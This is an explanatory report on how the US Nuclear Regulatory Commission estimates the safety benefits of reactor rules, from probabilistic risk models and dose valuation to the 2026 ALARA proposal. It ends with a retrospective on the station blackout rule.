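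The initiating event can be a shared cause too. A storm that brings down power lines may also delay the crews who repair them, so the probability of restoring power in time depends on what caused the outage. The NRC directs analysts to consider whether a safety system would realistically be available after the initiating event, such as an earthquake.

### When a rule adds a way to fail

The cut-set formula compares the frequencies of cut sets already in the base case. The NRC warns that a rule can also create new cut sets, which the formula does not include.

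Suppose the rule in the example also requires an automatic switch that can connect the plant to a spare power line. A fault in the switch cuts off both grid and backup power 0.0002 times a year, and the operators then fail to restore power in time with probability 0.05. This new cut set adds 0.00001 to the adjusted CDF, raising it to 0.00002. The rule's true credit is therefore 0.00002, although the formula still gives 0.00003. If the fault occurred 0.0006 times a year, or about once in 1,700 years, it would cancel the whole benefit.

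To catch this, analysts have to add the new equipment to the model and search for cut sets again. They can then use the same subtraction, treating a cut set that exists in only one case as having zero frequency in the other. They will still miss a new failure path if nobody thinks to put it in the model.

### What plants would do without the rule

The base case is a forecast of what would happen if the NRC did not adopt the rule, and it may differ from how plants operate today. In its guidelines, the NRC tells analysts to assume that owners already follow all existing requirements and their own written commitments, and to include the effects of other rules being adopted at the same time. Analysts of a rule on generators, for instance, should count earlier generator improvements and the portable backup equipment, called FLEX, that plants acquired after Fukushima. The NRC has no formal process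 for tracking how safety improvements overlap, so it asks analysts to account for the overlap as best they can.

Voluntary measures are harder to account for because owners can drop them. Suppose that in the example the industry has already agreed to improve generator maintenance, and that this has cut the probability of losing backup power to 0.005. If analysts give the industry's program no credit, the base-case CDF is still 0.00004 and they credit the rule with a reduction of 0.00003. If they give the program full credit, the base-case CDF is 0.00002 and the rule's credit falls by two-thirds, to 0.00001. If owners had also voluntarily adopted the faster recovery procedure, full credit for both measures would leave none for the rule.

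In the 1997 handbook, the NRC told analysts to give voluntary measures no credit in the base case and to show the result with credit as a sensitivity test. Revision 5 of the guidelines repeats this instruction in one passage, but its fuller discussion gives equal weight to the estimates with and without credit. If the rule has a net benefit under both estimates or a net cost under both, the staff report the range. If the choice of estimate would change that result or the staff's recommendation, they make a best estimate of how much credit the industry deserves.

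The staff give a voluntary measure more credit if owners have already paid most of its cost, committed to it in writing or made it standard practice. The staff also give more credit if the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, has formally made the measure mandatory for its members. This process does not cover measures needed for adequate protection, because the NRC does not leave those to voluntary action.

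A best estimate reflects the chance that owners would keep the measure going without the rule. If that chance is 70 percent in the example, the expected base-case CDF is 0.7 × 0.00002 + 0.3 × 0.00004 = 0.000026, and the rule is credited with a reduction of 0.000016. This is sensible for a rule that makes a voluntary practice compulsory, because much of the public benefit is protection against owners abandoning the practice.

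The same choice affects the cost estimate. If owners would pay for the maintenance anyway, the rule adds little to their costs, so the two estimates of net benefit may be closer together than the two estimates of risk reduction. PRAs describe plants as they operate and typically include voluntary measures, so analysts also have to check what is already in the model. To give voluntary measures no credit, analysts must first remove them.

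### One estimate for many plants

The screening chart uses a single figure for a class of plants. The staff normally calculate it from one representative plant, and must justify their choice of plant. They then change the inputs to see how the result would differ at other plants.

The average internal-events CDF for pressurized-water reactors with dry containments at ambient pressure is 39 per million reactor-years, but the NRC lists individual estimates from 1.6 to 77. If a rule cut this CDF by a quarter at every plant, the average reduction would be just under 10 per million, slightly less than the chart's usual minimum. The reduction would be 19 per million at the plant with the highest CDF and 0.4 at the plant with the lowest.

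Averaging the inputs can also give the wrong answer. Suppose two hypothetical plants both have the worked example's 0.1 probability of not restoring power in time. One loses grid power 0.06 times a year, and its backup power fails with probability 0.015. The other loses grid power 0.02 times a year, and its backup power fails with probability 0.005. The averages of these inputs match the worked example, which gives a CDF of 0.00004. But the plants' actual CDFs are 0.00009 and 0.00001, which average 0.00005. The generic estimate is too low because the plant that loses grid power more often also has less reliable backup power.

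The age of the model also matters, because average CDF from internal events has fallen significantly since owners studied their plants in the 1990s. An analyst who used one of those studies without updating it could credit a new rule with removing risk that owners had already removed.

For a first screening, the staff can use the highest core damage frequency (CDF) in the class and assume the largest plausible benefit. If the proposal still falls short, they can drop it with little risk of rejecting a worthwhile rule, provided the model covers the relevant accidents.

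### SPAR models and SAPHIRE

A real PRA has too many cut sets to work through by hand, so NRC staff use a program called SAPHIRE (Systems Analysis Program for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations). An analyst enters the event trees, fault trees and failure data. For each accident sequence, SAPHIRE combines the fault trees of the systems that fail and finds the sets of faults that would disable all of them. It discards sets whose probability falls below a cutoff the analyst chooses and simplifies the rest. For example, if the same fuel tank appears in two generators' fault trees, the program reduces "the tank fails and the tank fails" to "the tank fails".

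The cutoff is another reason to search for cut sets again in the adjusted case, since a rule may raise the frequency of an accident that was too unlikely to keep in the base case. Adding the cut sets' frequencies together double-counts any occasion when two of them occur at once. This hardly matters when the probabilities are small, but it can matter after a severe earthquake, when many failures are likely. SAPHIRE offers three ways to calculate the total, which trade speed against accuracy.

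The program also calculates importance measures, which analysts can use to see where a rule could help. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of the CDF that comes from cut sets containing a given failure, which is the most a rule could remove by preventing that failure. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the CDF would rise if a component were certain to fail. For backup power in the worked example, this factor is 100, because the CDF would rise from 0.00004 to 0.004.

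The NRC's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models supply the plant-specific trees and data. An analyst can open a plant's model in SAPHIRE, change the values the rule affects and recalculate the CDF. Because the models follow the same conventions, the staff can repeat this for different designs and compare the results.

The NRC notes that SPAR models may need to be more advanced than the owners' models in some areas, including the recovery of electrical power. All the internal-events models now include FLEX equipment, but only some reactors have SPAR models for external events, shutdown or large early releases. The staff routinely update about six models a year, so a model may be several years behind changes at its plant.

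### From core damage to release

A rule that lowers CDF may not lower the frequency of radioactive releases by the same proportion. To calculate the change in release frequency, analysts group core damage sequences into plant damage states, sets of accidents they expect to develop in similar ways. They use a second event tree to model how the containment could respond to each state, then sort the resulting releases into categories by size and timing.

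In simplified form, the large early release frequency (LERF) is:

LERF = Σ Dₛcₛ

Dₛ is the frequency of plant damage state s, and cₛ is the probability that an accident in that state leads to a large early release. A rule can lower LERF by reducing either one, but only reducing Dₛ lowers CDF.

The table compares three invented rules. The first is the rule from the worked example, with a 10 percent chance that core damage leads to a large early release. The second prevents a pipe break that damages the core twice per million reactor-years and carries radioactive material past the containment 90 percent of the time. The third strengthens the containment, which lowers the chance of a large early release after core damage from 10 to 5 percent in the worked example's base case.

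| Invented rule | Reduction in CDF per million reactor-years | Reduction in LERF per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Better backup power and faster recovery | 30 | 3 |
| Prevention of the pipe break | 2 | 1.8 |
| Stronger containment | 0 | 2 |

The first rule lowers core damage frequency fifteen times as much as the second, but lowers large early release frequency less than twice as much. The third gets no credit for lowering core damage frequency, although it prevents more large early releases than the second.

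A rule can also change the mix of accidents that remain. If it mainly prevents slow accidents, which leave time to protect the containment, a larger share of the remaining core damage accidents will lead to an early release. Analysts therefore need to recalculate the release frequencies rather than reduce the old LERF in proportion to the CDF.

If a rule changes only how often accidents happen, the NRC lets analysts reuse existing estimates of the harm from each type of release. If the rule also changes how much radioactive material escapes or how many people it reaches, they have to recalculate the harm.

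## Turning lower accident frequency into averted harm

Once analysts know how far a rule lowers the frequency of each type of release, they need to know how much harm each type would do. NRC staff estimate this with MACCS (the MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System), a program that Sandia National Laboratories developed for the agency. MACCS covers Level 3 of a PRA.

### From a release to a collective dose

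An analyst first specifies how much of each radioactive material escapes, when, at what height and with how much heat. The analyst also enters weather records, the number of people living at each distance and direction from the plant, land use, and assumptions about evacuation.

MACCS then calculates how the wind carries and spreads the material and how much settles on the ground. It estimates the dose people receive from the passing cloud, the air they breathe, contaminated ground, and food and water. Evacuation and sheltering reduce the early doses. Over the following months and years, the authorities may move people away, clean up land, ban crops or abandon property. These measures lower the dose and add to the cost. The harm from a release depends heavily on whether the wind blows toward a city or out to sea, so analysts run many weather sequences and usually take the average.

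The main health result is the collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses. A rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for biological harm, and an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources. The collective dose is 1,000 person-rem whether 1,000 people each receive 1 rem or 100,000 people each receive 0.01 rem. For reactor rules, the staff normally count only people within 50 miles of the plant, a limit that became contentious in later decisions.

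For each type of release, analysts multiply the reduction in its frequency by the collective dose that release would cause. They add up the results to get the total dose a rule averts. The table continues the example of better backup power and faster recovery, which lowered core damage frequency (CDF) by 0.00003 per reactor-year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Type of release | Share of core damage accidents | Reduction in frequency per reactor-year | Person-rem per accident | Person-rem averted per year |
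|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and early | 10% | 0.000003 | 5,500,000 | 16.5 |
| Late | 40% | 0.000012 | 1,100,000 | 13.2 |
| Small leaks from an intact containment | 50% | 0.000015 | 20,000 | 0.3 |
| All core damage accidents | 100% | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 (average) | 30 |

The rule averts 30 person-rem a year. More than half of that comes from preventing the 10% of accidents that have a large early release. If the rule prevented only accidents in which the containment holds, the same reduction in core damage frequency would avert 0.6 person-rem a year.

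The 30 person-rem is an average over a very long time. In almost every year there would be no accident and so no dose to avert, but an accident would cause a dose of around a million person-rem.

### Four kinds of harm

Reducing the public's radiation dose is only one part of the benefit. Under the NRC's guidelines, analysts also estimate an accident's effects on workers' health, on property outside the plant and on the plant itself. Offsite costs include moving people, cleaning or abandoning land, and destroying crops. Onsite costs include cleaning up the damaged reactor and buying electricity to replace its output.

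Workers' health is usually the smallest of the four. The 1997 handbook's best estimates were 3,300 person-rem to workers during a severe accident and 20,000 during the cleanup. At the NRC's current value of $5,200 per person-rem, that is about $121 million per accident, compared with $5.2 billion for the million person-rem to the public in the example.

The containment mostly determines which of the other three is largest. At Three Mile Island, where it held, about 2 million people received an average of about 0.001 rem each. Their collective dose of 2,000 person-rem would be valued at about $10 million today, while the cleanup cost about $1 billion. When a containment fails, public health and offsite property usually account for most of the harm, and either can be larger. A stricter limit on when people may return home shifts harm from health to property, because fewer people live on contaminated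 land and more need housing elsewhere.

Suppose an average accident in the example would also do $6 billion of damage to offsite property and $3 billion to onsite property. Multiplying each loss by 0.00003 gives the rule's yearly benefit.

| Kind of harm | Loss per accident | Benefit of the rule per year |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | $5.2 billion | $156,000 |
| Workers' health | $0.12 billion | $3,600 |
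| Offsite property | $6 billion (invented) | $180,000 |
| Onsite property | $3 billion (invented) | $90,000 |
| Total | $14.3 billion | about $430,000 |

The guidelines list routine exposure under separate headings, and it can count against a rule. If workers received 10 person-rem while installing the new equipment, the staff would subtract $52,000 from the benefit. That dose is nearly certain, whereas the accident dose is very unlikely.

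### The price of a person-rem

The NRC first put a dollar value on radiation dose in 1975, in a rule on the small amounts of radioactive material that reactors release in normal operation. Studies cited in that rulemaking gave values from $10 to $980 per person-rem. The Commission found no consensus and recognized that the choice involved "aesthetic, moral, and human values that are difficult to quantify". It adopted $1,000 as an interim measure. The rule still contains that figure, and applicants must use it when they design systems for treating radioactive waste.

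For other purposes, the value has changed twice. In 1985 the staff decided that $1,000 should cover all losses outside the plant, including property. In 1995 the NRC raised it to $2,000 and limited it to health effects, so analysts had to estimate property damage separately. The current value, $5,200 in 2014 dollars, comes from Revision 1 of NUREG-1530, the NRC's report on how to convert radiation dose into dollars.

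The increase is smaller after adjusting for inflation. The consumer price index rose more than fourfold between 1975 and 2014, so the original $1,000 was equivalent to about $4,400 in 2014 dollars. The NRC used $2,000 for about two decades without adjusting it for inflation. Under Revision 1, the staff update the value every year for inflation and growth in real earnings.

The $5,200 is the product of two numbers:

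$9.0 million × 0.00058 per person-rem = about $5,200 per person-rem

The $9.0 million is the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of a million people would pay $9 to lower their risk by one in a million, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Economists often estimate this value from the extra wages workers receive in dangerous jobs. These estimates can be wrong if, for example, employers pay more in those jobs because the workers are unusually productive. The NRC averaged the values used by the Department of Transportation ($9.3 million) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, $8.7 million) rather than conducting its own study.

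The 0.00058 is the EPA's estimate of the chance of a fatal cancer per rem, averaged over the US population. At that rate, a million person-rem would cause about 580 cancer deaths, and the 30 person-rem a year in the example corresponds to one expected death every 57 years. In 1995 the NRC used a higher figure, 0.00073, which included an allowance for nonfatal cancers and hereditary effects. The current figure covers only deaths, to match the value of a statistical life. The staff are developing a separate method for nonfatal cancers.

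The NRC has analysts test their results with values of $2,600 and $7,800, 50 percent below and above the best estimate. That range is about right if only one of the two inputs is uncertain. If both were 50 percent lower or both 50 percent higher, the value would be about $1,300 or nearly $12,000. Varying only the cancer risk across the EPA's 90 percent confidence interval, 0.00028 to 0.001, gives $2,500 to $9,000.

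The NRC does not allow analysts to use the value of $5,200 per person-rem for doses high enough to kill someone soon after the accident, or for other direct tissue damage. The agency handles those cases individually, because people's willingness to pay for a tiny reduction in risk does not show what a particular person's life is worth. For high doses or dose rates that do not cause immediate illness, Revision 1 directs analysts to use a higher cancer risk by removing the reduction, by a factor of 1.5, that the EPA's figure includes for low or slowly received doses. That could raise the value of a person-rem by as much as half.

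### From a yearly benefit to a present value

The owner pays for new equipment soon after the NRC adopts a rule, but the benefit accumulates over the plant's remaining life. Analysts therefore discount future benefits, which means counting them for less the later they arrive. If a yearly benefit B lasts for n years and the discount rate is r, its present value is:

PV = B × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r

The example's public health benefit is $156,000 a year. Over 20 years it totals $3.12 million without discounting, but its present value is $2.32 million at a 3 percent discount rate and $1.65 million at 7 percent. These present values are calculated as if each year's benefit arrives at the end of the year. The guidelines also cover continuous discounting, which spreads the benefit through the year and gives slightly higher results, $2.35 million and $1.68 million.

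If the rule cost $2 million per plant, the public health benefit alone would justify it at a 3 percent discount rate but not at 7 percent, even with the same risk model.

The next table changes one input at a time. The added dose beyond 50 miles is invented.

| Change to the example | Present value at 7% | Present value at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $1.65 million | $2.32 million |
| Half as many people nearby | $0.83 million | $1.16 million |
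| Three times as many people nearby | $4.96 million | $6.96 million |
| Count people out to 100 miles, adding 60% to the dose | $2.64 million | $3.71 million |
| 10 years of plant life left | $1.10 million | $1.33 million |
| 40 years of plant life left | $2.08 million | $3.61 million |
| $2,600 per person-rem | $0.83 million | $1.16 million |
| $7,800 per person-rem | $2.48 million | $3.48 million |

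The population rows assume that the additional or missing people are distributed around the plant like the rest. Doses generally fall with distance, but a 100-mile radius covers four times the area of a 50-mile radius. A large city just outside the 50-mile line can add a lot of collective dose even if each resident receives only a small dose.

A plant's remaining life affects the benefit less at a higher discount rate. Increasing it from 20 years to 40 raises the benefit by 55 percent at a 3 percent discount rate and by 26 percent at a 7 percent rate. Each year the NRC takes to adopt a rule also reduces its benefit, because the plants have fewer years left to run.

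### Adding up very small doses

Collective dose is a good measure of harm only if a rem does the same harm whether one person receives it or many people share it. The NRC assumes this under the linear no-threshold model, in which the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose and even the smallest dose adds some risk.

In one hypothetical accident, 40,000 people each receive 5 rem. In another, 2 million people each receive 0.1 rem. The collective dose is 200,000 person-rem in both, so the model predicts 116 cancer deaths in each. Each exposed person's added risk of dying from cancer is about 1 in 340 in the first accident and about 1 in 17,000 in the second.

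Nobody could confirm the 116 deaths in the second accident by counting cancers. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, so 400,000 of the 2 million people would be expected to die of them without the accident, and chance alone would typically change that number by several hundred. The studies behind the model have the same problem at low doses. In its 2007 recommendations, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) wrote that studies of atomic bomb survivors show cancer risk rising in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, differences in ordinary cancer rates and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

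Researchers therefore have to extrapolate to low doses. Cells can repair some radiation damage, which could make small doses less harmful than the model predicts. But for there to be a threshold below which radiation does no harm, that repair would have to work perfectly at low doses, and the NRC has found no scientific consensus that it does. The agency cites *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies* (2020), which analyzed data on doses of 10 rem or less and concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem.

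A threshold of that size could still matter in a cost-benefit analysis, because many people may live for years on slightly contaminated land after an accident. If 40 percent of the dose in the worked example went to people who each received less than 1 rem, and those doses did no harm, the benefit at 7 percent would fall from $1.65 million to $0.99 million. Analysts can run MACCS with a cutoff for small doses to test how much a result depends on them.

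The ICRP recommends the linear model for setting protection standards but advises against adding up trivial doses across large populations to predict deaths. Its concern is that the total looks like a forecast, even though nobody knows whether doses that small carry any real risk. A regulator comparing two rules still has to give small doses some value, and choosing zero assumes they are harmless. Showing how much of the benefit comes from doses below 1 rem is more useful than reporting only the total.

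### The July 2026 proposal

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). NRC licensees must stay within the legal dose limits whatever the cost. ALARA also requires them to make every reasonable effort to keep doses as far below those limits as practical, taking cost into account. The order also directed the agency to consider fixed limits below which licensees would not need to reduce doses further.

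The NRC published its response as a proposed rule on July 15, 2026, and took comments until August 31, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The NRC keeps the linear model as the most appropriate one available and concludes that the science does not support a fixed safe limit for cancer risk. In 2021, it rejected three petitions to abandon the model, in which the petitioners argued that low doses are good for people. The proposed rule would still remove ALARA from the NRC's regulations and guidance.

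The NRC objects that ALARA has no clear stopping point. It says inspectors and companies came to expect any dose reduction, however small, and some companies spent far more per person-rem than the value in NUREG-1530. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, also holds that ALARA has often turned into minimizing dose at any cost. But in NUREG-1530, the NRC itself described high spending as a valid response to labor costs. A company may pay more than $5,200 to avoid a person-rem because it has few workers with a particular skill and needs to keep them below their dose limits.

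The NRC's proposal would replace ALARA with requirements for more protection as expected doses rise. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) gives two of the steps for workers, whose limit would stay at 5 rem a year. Companies would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor the individual doses of those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Below the limit, companies could decline to add protection if they showed that it would cost too much, and the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold.

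The NRC uses that number in regulatory analyses to help decide whether it may impose a rule. Under the proposal, a company could also use it to help decide when to stop adding protection for its workers. The figure comes from NUREG-1530 and is in 2014 dollars. By 2024, inflation alone would have raised it from $5,200 to about $6,900. A shield that averted 10 person-rem for $60,000 would cost $6,000 per person-rem, which is too expensive at $5,200 but worth buying at $6,900.

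The draft regulatory analysis for the proposal estimates yearly savings of about $9.5 million for industry, $0.7 million for the NRC and $0.2 million for state regulators. According to the NRC's summary of that analysis, exposure would stay within safe limits, but the summary gives no dollar figure for any increase in dose below those limits. Under the linear model, such an increase does harm. At $5,200 per person-rem, about 2,000 additional person-rem a year would cancel the $10.5 million saving, and at $6,900 it would take about 1,500. If 100,000 workers were exposed, 2,000 person-rem a year would be an extra 0.02 rem each.

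Nobody knows whether doses would rise that much. The proposal lets companies keep their current programs, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects no major changes at the existing large reactors. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports the agency's position that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That position is hard to reconcile with the proposal, since the limit for workers is 5 rem a year and the NRC accepts that any threshold for cancer is probably no higher than 1 rem.

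The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the NRC has no technical or practical basis for changing its use of either the linear model or ALARA. The NRC largely agrees about the linear model. It has a real argument for changing how it uses ALARA, because enforcement is unclear, but the savings do not show that the public and workers would be better off unless someone also estimates the change in dose.

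In February 2026, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed November 23, the deadline in the executive order, as the last date on the schedule for this rule. By September 1, the agency had moved the final rule to February 17, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). On that schedule, ALARA remains in the regulations for now. The proposal keeps the linear model, so it gives the staff no reason to change how they add up doses from accidents.

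### Displacement and lost trust

Collective dose measures only radiation exposure, but an accident can also badly harm people who receive little radiation. After the Fukushima accident, more than 150,000 people left their homes, many of them for years. Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the strain of evacuation and its aftermath, many among elderly people. In a consequence calculation, evacuation appears as a health benefit because it lowers the evacuees' dose.

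Analysts count some of the cost of displacement under offsite property, including temporary housing and lost income. They do not normally put a price on the loss of a community, the disruption of medical care or years of anxiety. Suppose an average accident in the worked example displaced 50,000 people for four years, and each person would pay $25,000 to avoid each year of displacement, apart from the costs already counted. These invented figures would add $5 billion to the cost of an accident, almost as much as the public's radiation dose adds, and would raise the rule's benefit by $150,000 a year.

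Lost trust is harder to put a dollar value on because it affects plants that had no accident. No reactor in Japan operated between September 2013 and August 2015, and utilities had to burn imported fuel instead. Some of that cost came from new safety requirements and some from public opposition, and an analyst would have to separate the two before crediting a rule with preventing either. Three Mile Island released very little radiation but changed American nuclear regulation for decades, so the size of the effect may also have little to do with dose.

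NRC staff can describe these harms in words, and the guidelines include an appendix on weighing factors that analysts cannot quantify. But when a rule's estimated costs exceed the benefits that staff have calculated in dollars, its supporters have to persuade the Commission that the unpriced benefits are large enough to make up the difference.

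## The station blackout rule: predicted and later estimated gains

The station blackout rule, Section 50.63 of the NRC's regulations, is the most complete real example of a rule credited with reducing risk. NRC staff predicted its effect before the agency issued it in June 1988, and twelve years later they estimated what it had achieved.

A station blackout, the loss of both the grid and the emergency generators, leaves a plant dependent on its steam-driven pumps. These can cool the core for some hours, until their water supply or the batteries that power their controls run out. The systems that cool the containment have no power, so a radioactive release is more likely than after many other accidents.

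In NUREG-1032, their 1988 technical study of the problem, the staff found that plants lost grid power about once every ten years. Half of the losses lasted less than about 30 minutes, and 90 percent lasted three hours or less. Generators failed in about 2 percent of attempts to use them. A typical plant would therefore have a blackout about once in 10,000 reactor-years. The staff estimated that blackouts would damage the core at a typical plant 20 to 40 times per million reactor-years, out of a total of 60 to 80 from all causes.

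### How long a plant must last

The rule requires each plant to keep its core cool through a blackout of a specified length. That length depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, and how often and for how long the plant is likely to lose grid power. The NRC's guide to the rule gives lengths from 2 to 16 hours, and for most plants the length is 4 or 8. For example, a plant that has two generators and needs only one might have to last 4 hours if each generator fails in no more than 2.5 percent of attempts, and 8 hours if the rate is between 2.5 and 5 percent.

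Owners also had to maintain reliable generators, write procedures and train operators to restore power. If a plant could not last long enough, the owner had to change it, for instance by adding batteries.

### The 1988 forecast

The cost-benefit case for the rule is in the *Regulatory/Backfit Analysis* (NUREG-1109) by the NRC's Rubin (1988). The staff estimated core damage frequency (CDF) separately for 100 reactors. In the base case, they assumed that every plant could withstand a blackout for 2 hours. In the adjusted case, they assumed that each plant could withstand one for as long as the guide specified, which gave its operators more time to restore power. Rubin gives three examples.

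| Generators needed | Failure rate of each generator | CDF per million reactor-years if the plant lasts 2 hours | CDF under the rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 2.5% | 39 | 18 (4 hours) | 21 |
| Two of three | 5% | 90 | 6 (8 hours) | 84 |
| One of three | 2.5% | 10 | 4 (4 hours) | 6 |

The average for all 100 reactors fell from 42 to 16 per million reactor-years, a reduction of 26. That would put the rule in the middle band of the NRC's current screening chart, although the reduction at the plant in the last row would be below the usual minimum of 10.

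To estimate averted dose, the staff began with published estimates of the dose from a worst-case release at each site. They multiplied these by 0.33, because a blackout would release less material, and by 0.25, to count only people within 50 miles. For a reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, this reduced 36 million person-rem to about 3 million. The average adjusted dose was about 2 million. The staff then multiplied each plant's adjusted dose by its reduction in CDF and by 25 years of remaining life. The total averted dose for 100 reactors, including a small amount for workers, was about 145,000 person-rem, with a range of 66,500 to 216,500.

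The NRC staff expected the rule to cost industry $60 million and the agency $1.5 million. The staff had already raised most items in these estimates by 20 to 140 percent after industry complained that the draft costs were far too low. The rule would cost about $420 per person-rem averted, well under the NRC's $1,000 benchmark at the time.

That margin depended on leaving the averted dose undiscounted. Rubin discounted averted damage to the plants at 5 and 10 percent a year, but multiplied the dose by the full 25 years. Discounting the dose at 10 percent as well would raise the cost to about $1,170 per person-rem, slightly too much for the rule to pass. It would still pass if the staff also subtracted the $38 million they expected it to save in cleanup, repair and replacement power.

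### The later review

The retrospective study is NUREG-1776, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule*, which the NRC completed in 2000 and published in 2003. NRC staff compared numerical expectations from the rule and its supporting documents with what they called outcomes. The table shows where those outcomes came from.

| | 1988 forecast | Later figure | Basis of the later figure |
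|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with new procedures and training | 100 | 108 | Plant records |
| Plants modified | 39 | 72 | Plant records |
| Total cost | $61.5 million | $237 million | Records and estimates |
| Mean CDF from blackouts, per million reactor-years | 16 | 10 | Owners' risk models |
| Reduction in that CDF | 26 | 32 | One model's result subtracted from another's |
| Person-rem averted | 145,000 | 178,000 | Apparently the forecast, scaled up |

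The NRC concluded that the rule had been effective and had slightly exceeded its target for reducing risk. But the reduction of 32 is the old base case of 42 minus a new estimate of 10. The 42 comes from the staff's 1988 method, in which they assumed that every plant could last 2 hours in a blackout. The 10 comes from studies that plant owners did between 1991 and 1994, using their own models and data. The difference therefore includes any changes in modeling as well as in the plants.

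Some of the owners' inputs were also wrong. At eight plants, the actual rate of grid losses may have been 2 to 39 times what the owner assumed. Since CDF from blackouts rises in proportion to that rate, the estimates for those plants would be too low by the same factor. But generators typically performed better than the owners assumed, which would make many estimates too high.

The 178,000 person-rem figure adds no independent evidence. It equals 145,000 multiplied by 32/26, so the staff seem to have scaled up the forecast dose in proportion to the new estimate of CDF.

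Some owners made a better comparison by running the same model with and without a change to the plant or its procedures. At Calvert Cliffs, two additional generators lowered total CDF by 24 percent. At Monticello in Minnesota, a procedure for disconnecting nonessential equipment from the batteries lowered it by 17 percent. At Fermi in Michigan, a new connection between power supplies lowered it by 49 percent. A change of model cannot explain these reductions, but they are still calculations, and they are available only for plants whose owners reported them.

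### Generators and grid losses

The staff had direct evidence on how often generators fail from a survey of 78 plants published in 1986. Only 11 plants had a formal program for keeping generators reliable. Average generator reliability was below 95 percent at 11 plants, including two where it was below 90 percent. After the rule, every plant had a program, and only 3 of 102 averaged below 95 percent. The NRC says in one place that the count of 3 takes into account time out of service for maintenance, and in another that it does not.

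The industry average changed much less. Before the rule, generators failed in 1.4 percent of tests and 2.2 percent of real emergencies. Afterward, excluding maintenance, the average failure rate was 1.5 percent at plants with a 95 percent reliability target and 2.2 percent at plants with a 97.5 percent target. The comparison is rough because the definitions of failure differ. But Rubin reported that reliability had been improving slightly since 1976, and the later studies found no trend between 1987 and 1998. Most plausibly, the worst plants improved and the rest stayed about the same.

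Maintenance weakens the result further, because a generator that has been taken apart cannot start. Of the 44 plants with the 97.5 percent target, about 36 met it when the staff excluded time spent on maintenance while the reactor was running, but only 8 met it when they included that time. The rule may have contributed to this, since several owners who added a power supply won permission to take their original generators out of service for longer. At North Anna in Virginia, the limit rose from 3 days to 14. The NRC estimated that having a generator out of service 4 percent of the time could raise a plant's CDF by more than 10 per million reactor-years, about a third of the reduction it attributed to the rule.

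Even a simple count of failures depends on how owners test. At two plants, the owners' last 100 starts indicated a reliability of 99 percent or more, but the figure was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when analysts counted only real emergencies and tests that resembled them. Chance also affects the count at a single plant. A generator with a true reliability of 95 percent has about a 12 percent chance of failing no more than twice in 100 starts, which would make it appear to meet the higher target.

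The staff also had records of grid losses from two overlapping periods.

| Cause of the loss | Per year, 1968–1985 | Per year, 1980–1996 | Median time to restore power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults at the plant | 0.087 | 0.04 | 18 minutes, later 20 |
| Failure of the grid | 0.018 | 0.0019 | 36 minutes, later 140 |
| Weather | 0.009 | 0.0066 | 4.5 hours, later 1.2 to 2.4 |

Together, these losses became less than half as frequent. But the rule mainly addressed surviving a loss of grid power, so it probably caused little of that decline. Weather-related losses, which include most of the long outages, declined least. Between 1990 and 1998, nine losses at running reactors lasted four hours or more. The NRC found that restoring power could take 28 hours after a tornado and four and a half days after a hurricane, far longer than the 4 or 8 hours for which plants had prepared. For such cases, it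 relied on early shutdowns and additional power supplies. In October 2011, seven months after the Fukushima accident, the NRC approved work on a new rule for prolonged blackouts (NRC 2013).

### Turkey Point in the hurricane

The strongest evidence that the rule helped comes from Turkey Point in Florida, which Hurricane Andrew struck in August 1992. The plant's two reactors originally shared two emergency generators, each rated at 2,850 kilowatts, with five lower-grade generators as further backup. Because of the rule, the owner had added two more emergency generators.

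Water from the storm damaged the equipment that connected the five backup generators, so none was available. The four emergency generators carried a total load of about 3,400 kilowatts. About three and a half days into the storm, one of the original pair stopped, and operators needed two and a half hours to restart it. Without the new generators, the other original generator would have had to carry a load 19 percent above its rating. The NRC judged that it would most likely have failed unless operators quickly reduced the load.

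The damage, the load and the stopped generator are all on record. It is reasonable to infer that the new generators prevented a blackout, but not that the rule also prevented core damage, because by then the reactors' decay heat had been falling for days and the steam-driven pumps might have kept the cores cool for two and a half hours.

Other events exposed weaknesses in the new equipment. In 1998 a tornado cut grid power to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for 28 hours. The plant's additional generator depended on batteries that would have run down in about that time without outside power. If the main emergency generators had failed early in the outage, the additional one might not have been available when operators needed it. At another plant, circuit breakers could not connect the additional supply to a system that had already lost power, although the supply was installed for that situation.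 A risk model that treats the additional supply as independent of the others would overstate the rule's risk reduction at such plants.

### What owners would have done anyway

In June 1986, three months after the NRC proposed the rule, an industry group offered a voluntary program instead. Owners would reduce the risk at sites in the 8-hour group, write blackout procedures and monitor their generators. The NRC staff calculated what the rule would add if owners reduced the risk at the 8-hour sites voluntarily. The dose the rule was credited with averting fell by more than half, from 145,000 person-rem to 61,000, and the cost fell to $42 million. The rule still passed the cost-benefit test, at about $690 per person-rem.

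The industry offered that program when regulation was already on the way, so it is uncertain how much of it would have survived without the rule. *Dark and Dangerous*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes more than a decade of strenuous industry objections to the safety upgrades. The group has long criticized the industry, but the dispute over costs supports its view that many owners would not have acted without pressure.

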